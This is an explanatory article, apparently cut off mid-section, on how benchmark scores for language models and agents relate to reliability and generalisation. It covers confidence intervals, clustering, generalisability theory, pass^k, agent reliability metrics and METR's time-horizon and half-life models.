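# Measuring reliability and generalisation in language models, and what benchmark accuracy says about understanding

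## Tasks, task families and what an accuracy score says

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. People use these programs to answer questions, write software and carry out longer assignments. Developers and researchers compare them mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with rules for marking the answers. The usual result is accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly. Readers tend to infer from this number that the model will get the same questions right again (reliability) and will manage questions unlike those in the test (generalisation). Many also suppose that it understands the subject about as well as a person with the same mark. A benchmark score supports these expectations to very different degrees, and some hardly at all.

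Schools and psychologists had to interpret test scores long before language models existed. An intelligence test consists of a few dozen puzzles, but people read the score as a sign of a more general ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares models to test takers and benchmark questions to test items, and argues that any interpretation of the score needs a justification in both cases. Researchers who test language models have therefore taken many of their statistical methods from educational measurement.

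### How a model comes to give an answer

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

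All of this changes the model's weights, but in-context learning does not. A user who puts three solved sums in the prompt, the text that the model receives, may get a better answer to a fourth sum than a user who poses the fourth sum alone. The improvement lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

A language model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This is because the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens.

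Many tests also place the model inside a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and context. A harness might let the model run a program and read the output before answering. A score from such a test measures the model and harness together. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement treats the combination as the test taker because the harness's search strategy and error recovery contribute substantially to performance.

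### Accuracy and the hold-out principle

An item is one question or assignment together with a rule for marking it. For example, the question "47 + 38 = ?" and the rule that the final number must be 85 make up an item. If each of n items gets a mark of 1 or 0, and sᵢ is the mark on item i, the accuracy is s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n.

This number records that the model got 450 of 500 items right, which needs little defence. Applying it to items that nobody has tried yet requires what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls a generalisation inference. The inference goes from the empirical error (the average loss on the test items) to the expected error (the average loss over the whole distribution behind them). Machine learning normally accepts this inference if the tester drew the items at random from that distribution and nobody used them in making the model. The second condition is called the hold-out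 principle.

A program that only stores 500 sums with their answers scores 100% on those sums and fails on practically every other. If the tester instead uses 500 different sums that were kept back, the stored answers are useless, and the score fairly estimates how the program would do on new sums from the same source. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a testing programme based on this principle. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers have no access to the programme's datasets, which lowers the risk that test material gets into training data and inflates the scores.

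With both conditions met, accuracy estimates average success on further items drawn in the same way. Any broader conclusion needs an extra assumption. For example, a score of 90% on three-digit sums does not estimate accuracy on ten-digit sums. It also does not mean that the model has a 90% chance of solving each three-digit sum, because the model might get nine tenths of them right on every run and the rest wrong on every run. Nor does the score show how the model reached its answers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) has "understanding" in its title but claims only that its scores reflect observed performance, not underlying competence. It adds that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain.

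An accuracy score can be used to estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, the estimates of the two quantities were close, but their uncertainty differed. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's answers to each question. Generalised accuracy has a wider interval because the selection of questions also varies by chance. As a result, two models in a league table can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, as NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, notes. Anyone who uses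 a score to choose a model for new work wants the generalised figure and has to accept its wider interval.

### Sampling error

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The size of the noise follows from ordinary survey statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions of a benchmark are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. If the draws are independent and the marks are 1 or 0, the standard error of the accuracy is

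SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ).

For a score of 90% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, on each side of the score, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the test were repeated many times with newly drawn items, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true average. Because the number of items is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

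The calculation counts every item as a separate piece of evidence. Often it isn't one. Suppose that the 500 items come from 50 templates with 10 variants each, so that one word problem appears ten times with new names and numbers. A model that misreads the template will tend to fail all ten. Miller's correction adds to the squared standard error a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

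SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs, each pair counted in both orders.

The formula simplifies when all clusters have the same size m and marks within a cluster have correlation ρ. Each item then shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and each of these adds on average ρ times the variance of one item. The variance of the score therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 items then give the same precision as about 500/5.5 ≈ 91 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±2.6 to about ±6.2 points. If a model always got either all the variants of a template right or all of them wrong, the 500 items would give the same precision as only 50 independent ones, and the margin would be ±8.3 points.

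Real benchmarks show effects of this size, so the number of items alone is a poor guide to a test's precision. Miller computed the simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, which makes the test about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

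Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their overall scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 87% on the same 500 independent questions. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the margin on the difference is ±3.9 points, so the 3-point gap could well be noise. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question instead. If the two models' marks correlate at 0.5, this reduces the margin to ±2.8 points, slightly less than the gap. Miller also gives a planning example, with plausible variances, in which an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five.

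None of these margins accounts for selection. A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result has used the benchmark to choose the model, which breaks the hold-out principle even though no item entered the training data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the score's noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of versions. For 27 versions the multiplier is about 2. If all 27 have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested on its own 500 fresh items, the best score will on average be about 2.7 points too high. The number 27 comes from a real case cited by Messing, in which Singh and colleagues (2025) documented 27 private variants of the model Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where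 people vote between two models' answers. Only the top scorer's result became public.

### Task families and the reference-class problem

The phrase "further items drawn in the same way" has a definite meaning only if someone has stated how the items are drawn. A task family is the set of items that a stated rule or generator produces. To specify one, a tester has to give the rule or generator, the features that may vary between items, and the settings that control difficulty.

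For example, a generator for addition problems might choose a number of digits, draw two whole numbers of that length at random, insert them into a sentence and compute the answer. The number of digits can vary, and so can the wording, which might be "47 + 38", "Add 47 to 38" or a story about apples, but there are always two addends. Difficulty depends on the number of digits and on carries, where a column adds up to ten or more and a 1 is added to the next column.

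The generator also sets how often each kind of item appears, which affects the accuracy score. About 24% of random two-digit sums need no carry, compared with fewer than 1% of random eight-digit sums, so a tester who lengthens the numbers also removes nearly all the easy cases, perhaps without noticing. A hypothetical model might get 98% of two-digit sums without carries right and 78% of those with carries. It would score about 83% on random two-digit sums and 88% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds, and each score would be correct for its own task family.

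Difficulty settings need to be checked against data, because different tasks may be hard for people and for models. NIST's team used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST leaves open whether this is because models and people differ or because the labels were poor.

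Stating the task family does not settle what a single result is evidence for. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and nothing in the case itself determines which class is the right one. For example, the item "A warehouse holds 4,578 crates and receives 3,694 more. How many does it hold now?" is a four-digit addition, an addition with three carries, a one-step word problem, a question about stock-keeping and a piece of school arithmetic. Suppose a model's past record is 97% on four-digit additions, 90% on additions with three carries and 82% on one-step word problems. All three figures are defensible forecasts of its chance of answering the warehouse question correctly, even though they differ.

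Narrowing the class to one-step word problems with four-digit numbers and three carries makes it fit the case better, but leaves few tested items and a larger margin of error. If the class is narrowed to the warehouse question alone, a tester can measure only how often the model gets that question right on repeated runs. No class both fits the case perfectly and has plenty of data, so a tester has to choose one, and should do so before seeing the results.

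The same problem appears when generalising from a test to a larger family of tasks. Five hundred random four-digit sums all belong to school arithmetic, but a score on them is no guide to performance on fractions. The score estimates accuracy on the family from which the tester drew the items, weighted by how often each kind of item is drawn. It estimates accuracy on a larger family only if we assume that the untested tasks resemble the tested ones.

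Most benchmark makers wrote their questions by hand or collected them from examinations and websites, without using a generator. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems. This is generous, because nobody has a list of all coding problems to draw from, and the makers took what they could find, mark and publish. The confidence interval therefore refers to a population that the reader has to imagine, and two readers who agree on 90% ± 2.6 points can still disagree about which problems that figure covers.

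### Generalisability theory

Changing the wording of the instructions, the run or the harness could change a score, just as changing the items could. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalisability theory in 1963 for this situation, which is familiar in educational measurement from examinations where both the questions and the examiners vary. In the theory, each such source of variation is called a facet. Testers measure how much each facet contributes to the variance of scores, then calculate how much a given test design reduces each contribution by averaging.

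Take one model, a family of sums and a set of admissible wordings. The mark on item i under wording v in run r is a sum of parts:

mark = overall mean + item effect + wording effect + item-by-wording effect + run effect.

The item effect is large and negative for a sum that the model usually gets wrong. The wording effect shifts all sums alike. The item-by-wording effect, an interaction, covers cases such as a sum that fails only when it appears as a story. The run effect is what still varies when item and wording stay the same. If the parts are independent, their variances add up. For an average over N items, V wordings and R runs, with every item appearing under every wording, the variance of the score is

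σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR).

Suppose that the model's true accuracy is 90%, so the variance of a single mark is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090. Suppose also that items account for 0.045 of this variance, wordings for 0.001, the interaction between items and wordings for 0.020, and runs for 0.024. The margins for several test designs show that wording is not negligible, even though it accounts for only about 1% of the total variance.

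| Design | Answers to mark | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording, one run | 500 | ±6.7 points |
| 5,000 items, one wording, one run | 5,000 | ±6.3 points |
| 500 items, one wording, ten runs | 5,000 | ±6.6 points |
| 500 items, ten wordings, one run | 5,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 500 items split evenly among ten wordings, one run | 500 | ±3.3 points |

The margin is this wide because every answer shares a single wording. The variance due to wording is 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3 points, and neither more items nor more runs reduce it. Ten times as many items narrow the margin by less than half a point, whereas spreading the original 500 items over ten wordings halves it without adding any. What counts as error depends on the task family the claim covers. If the claim covers only this wording, because the product will always use it, then wording is no longer a source of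 error and the margin for the first design returns to ±2.6 points.

To estimate the components, researchers run a pilot test, called a G-study, in which items, wordings and runs all vary. The calculation for future designs, as in the table, is called a D-study. The pilot has to include repeated runs. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with only one answer per item and wording, no statistical method can distinguish a sum that the model cannot do in story form from one that it got wrong by chance.

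Real tests differ widely in where their variance comes from. Messing ran such a study on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, with three models and four wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. Messing had left out a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses broke off before giving one. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, but the 2.7% figure applies to wordings that all state the answer format, and users do not always state it.

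When a test runs the model inside a harness, Messing treats the harness as a kind of wording. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

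The generalisability coefficient summarises how reliably a set of measurements ranks models. It is the variance due to lasting differences between models, divided by that variance plus the error variance that affects their ranking. A value near 1 means that another draw of items and conditions would leave the order nearly unchanged. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) computed it for five models on four safety benchmarks under four kinds of harness and obtained 0.251. The largest component, about 59% of the variance, was the interaction between model and benchmark, so models that did well on one benchmark did not reliably do well on another. Five models are very few for such an estimate, and the coefficient's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. The result does not support a general safety ranking of these models, but it is too imprecise to rule one out.

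The method can also measure the items. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested several models on 2,365 simple science questions from the benchmark ARC-Easy, under 32 prompt arrangements, to measure how reliably the results show which questions are hard for a given model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single arrangement gave a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. The average over all 32 reached at least 0.85 for every model that performed better than guessing. A list of the questions a model cannot answer is therefore unreliable if it comes from a single pass over a benchmark, even where the overall accuracy is well determined.

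Even when average accuracy is the same on two tasks, the sources of variation in the results can differ. NIST reports that a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether a logical argument is valid. Results differed more from question to question on the table problems than on the logic problems, but less when a model answered the same question again.

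## Reliability when the same task is repeated

Two models with the same accuracy can give very different results when they repeat the same task. Suppose model A always solves the same 80 items of a 100-item test and always fails the other 20, while model B solves every item with probability 0.8, independently on each run. Both average 80%. If each model attempts every item eight times, A solves 80 items on all eight attempts, but B solves only about 17 on all eight, because 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

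### pass@k and pass^k

Two quantities describe the difference. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its items. The table adds a model C, which always solves 60 items and solves each of the other 40 half the time.

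| Model | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80 items always, 20 never | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: every item with probability 0.8 | 80% | over 0.999 | 0.17 |
| C: 60 items always, 40 half the time | 80% | 0.998 | 0.60 |

A and B are the two extremes. For a model with accuracy a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a, and where it falls depends on how success varies between items. Accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate pass^k, so testers have to run the same items repeatedly.

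A high pass@k is useful when checking an answer takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm. For example, a programmer with good automatic tests can have a model write eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. This almost always works with model B, but extra attempts don't help with A. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer of three runs on yes-or-no questions raises B's accuracy from 80% to about 90%, while A's stays at 80%.

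Users need a high pass^k when every run takes effect immediately. A program that handles the same kind of refund request all day has to get each one right, because a later success does not undo a wrong payment. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in 2024 for τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

Both quantities describe repeated runs on the same item. If the eight items are instead different and drawn at random from a large family, A and B each have a 17% chance of solving all eight. But if A solves an item once, it will solve that item every time, whereas B's chance of solving an item again after one success is still 80%.

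If an item has c successes in n runs, a tester can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives this as the usual unbiased estimator. With five successes in six runs, 10 of the 20 possible selections of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.50. Cubing the observed success rate of 5/6 gives 0.58, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@k is the share of selections with at least one success.

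Results from METR, a non-profit research organisation, show where a real system falls between A and B. METR tests agents, which are models that a harness allows to act through tools over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR ran each task six times, as it normally does, pass^6 was about 0.33 and pass@6 about 0.67. An agent with an independent 50% chance on every task would have a pass^6 of 0.016 and a pass@6 of 0.98, so GPT-5 was much closer to model A. The same holds for METR's data as a whole. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Zhao takes this comparison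 from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

### Why runs differ even at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the standard arithmetic of most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

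A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The scheduling of parallel calculations on the chip can also change this order. The results differ only slightly, but if two tokens have almost equal probabilities, that can change which one is more probable. The model then continues a different text, and an agent might enter a different search term, find a different web page and finish with a different answer.

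### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such variation. It draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which it measures with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
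|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
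| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher confidence than a failed one |
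| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke a rule |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

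The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, using 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and pays refunds for simulated customers. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team kept only the 26 verified ones.

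Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, have no such setting, so the team ran them with the providers' defaults. Their runs may therefore include random sampling, which makes their consistency harder to compare with that of other models. On GAIA, changes in live web content between runs may also add variation.

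For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hasty users, with typos and abbreviations. Software simulated timeouts, server errors and other faults in 20% of tool calls, and the team also changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

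### What the consistency score measures

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for every model, with a corresponding gap between pass@k and pass^k. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

If a model solves a task with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², is twice this probability minus 1. Two runs of Model B have a 68% chance of agreeing on each item, so its true consistency is 0.36. Model A scores 1, and so does a model that fails every task on every run.

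With only a few runs, the formula gives values that are too high. Someone who decides each outcome by tossing a fair coin should score 0, but five tosses can never split evenly. A 3–2 split scores 0.04, a 4–1 split 0.36 and a 5–0 split 1, and the average over all possible results is 0.2. K runs add 4p(1 − p)/K to the true value on average, so with five runs model B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36. If the published score is s, then (Ks − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the true value, which brings the average back to 0 for the coin-tosser and 0.36 for model B. The correction doesn't change the order of the models if all have the same number of runs, but it makes the low scores even lower.

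The reward for constant failure matters more when comparing large and small models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes them vary more between runs. But if a small model never solves a task and a larger one solves it 30% of the time, the larger model is better on that task, yet its true consistency is 0.16 and the small model's is 1. The paper gives a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, the finding about model size is weak evidence that larger models are less dependable. For a user who needs success every time, pass^k is a better measure because it gives constant failure a score of 0.

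### Faults and paraphrases

Almost all the models coped well with simulated faults and altered data formats. This may be because the fault test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before returning an error. If the actual software works this way, a fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls. The paper also cautions that its changes to the environment cover only some of those that agents meet in practice.

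Paraphrased instructions separated the models more clearly. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different search. But the paraphrases were not always equally difficult. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases names France and Paris, which removes two reasoning steps. Experiments that control the wording more strictly avoid this problem.

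### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that fails on some tasks is easier to use if its confidence shows which ones. Calibration is the match between confidence and success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the extent to which the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. To measure it, a tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A fraction of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

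An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence on all of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 20 failures. Another agent solves the same number and reports 60% on every success and 50% on every failure. Its calibration is poor, because perfectly calibrated ratings for those two groups would be 100% and 0%. But its discrimination is perfect, so a user who accepted only results rated above 55% would accept no wrong ones.

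The Brier score combines the two properties. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.82, although the second is far more useful to someone who has to decide which results to check. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated agent that reports the same confidence for every task scores 0.76 if its accuracy is 60% and 0.91 if its accuracy is 90%. The predictability score can rise with accuracy even if confidence remains useless for telling successes from failures, although the paper presents its metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

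Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA, so newer models estimated their overall success rate better without getting better at identifying the tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, the main text reports a general improvement in discrimination, but a figure caption in the appendix describes most models' confidence as uninformative, with modest value only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

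### Does greater capability make reliability measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly overall while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but by less than their advantage in accuracy would suggest. Safety did improve, with the newest models breaking fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation there was a wrong refund or charge.

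The paper lists several limits. It used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and a language model judged safety. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. The small number of τ-bench tasks is a further weakness. By the usual formula for sampling error, a score of 80% from a single run of 26 tasks has a margin of about ±15 points. Repeated runs reduce only the part of this error that comes from variation between runs.

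One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a model that solves every task is automatically consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by reporting full confidence each time. On this view, developers only need to raise accuracy, and reliability will follow. In an appendix, the authors accept that this holds at perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and they expect new benchmarks to keep getting harder. Below 100%, two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developer can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

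The more often a task is repeated, the higher accuracy must be before reliability no longer needs its own measurement. At 80% accuracy, pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts succeed) can lie anywhere between 0.17 and 0.80. At 99% the range narrows to between 0.92 and 0.99, which for many purposes makes a separate measurement unnecessary. Over 100 repetitions, however, a model with 99% accuracy may have a chance as low as 37% of succeeding every time. Accuracy is therefore enough when someone repeats a task a few times with a nearly perfect model, but not for automated services that handle the same request hundreds of times a day.

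The appendix addresses a second objection, that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming program, for example, should produce different ideas each time. According to the appendix, users can leave out or reweight the dimensions that conflict with their purpose.

### Variation in the steps and in the result

Agents can take different steps and still reach the same result, so a difference between two runs is not necessarily a failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which differences matter. Six models made ten attempts each at each of 19 short office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, which produced 1,140 records of tool calls. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default.

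Yagubyan compared the order of tools in each pair of runs by counting how many tools one would have to insert, delete or replace to make the sequences match. If one run searches the emails, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The details the agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and message texts, were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.69. The final replies almost never matched word for word.

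Agents whose choice of tools varied more between runs tended to fail more often. The success rate was 90.2% for combinations of model and task with a tool-choice similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% for the rest. The correlation between similarity and success was modest, at 0.32. Part of this relationship follows from the marking scheme. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent had used all the required tools, so an agent that sometimes left one out had both a lower similarity and more failures. Variation in the details had no significant relationship with success.

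Vague instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did. On requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow," the overlap in details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. About 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, so comparing these steps with a reference run could reveal many deviations early.

Yagubyan found that the order of tools was stable, whereas agents on GAIA and τ-bench chose similar actions in varying order. This may be because Yagubyan's tasks were much shorter. Even the hard ones took three tool calls on average, which leaves little room for a different order. The study also used older models, the newest from 2025, and had only three or four tasks in each category.

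### Time horizons

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the agent takes. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt the work and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and used an expert's estimate for those. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

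METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β widens the gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. Both doubled at almost the same pace, about every 200 days.

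METR added the newest entry in its list, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. On the same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite no longer contains enough long tasks that the best agents fail. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, and the new results generally lay within the earlier confidence intervals.

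Those intervals are wide. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and more for models as strong as Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR timed were new to each task, and the tasks have clearer instructions and success criteria than most jobs.

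### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails, calls this a constant hazard. The probability of success is then

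S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, and h corresponds to their half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many successive steps, each with the same small chance of an error from which the agent could not recover. It also implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is only about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio, 0.25, was consistent with 0.32 given the uncertainty.

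Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits the half-life model much less well. On METR's original suite its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, and the agent should have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks. Changing one of the horizons by a factor of 2 would not close the gap, although the uncertainty for this model was larger than that. In the original paper, the 50% horizon was 4 to 6 times the 80% horizon, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25, also below the 0.32 that the half-life model predicts. The half-life model therefore seems to be consistently too optimistic about short tasks.

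In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which generalises the half-life model by adding a parameter, κ, that allows the hazard to change during a task. The hazard is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton obtained κ values of about 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for people.

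Even a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 does not fully account for Opus 4.5, because it predicts a ratio of 0.15. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would require κ ≈ 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that for other agents, which Ord found puzzling. The choice of curve matters even more at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve, and that neither curve fits the data better.

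### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The low ratio could come from a falling hazard, but it could also arise because tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. In a footnote to his original paper, Ord pointed out that mixing such tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

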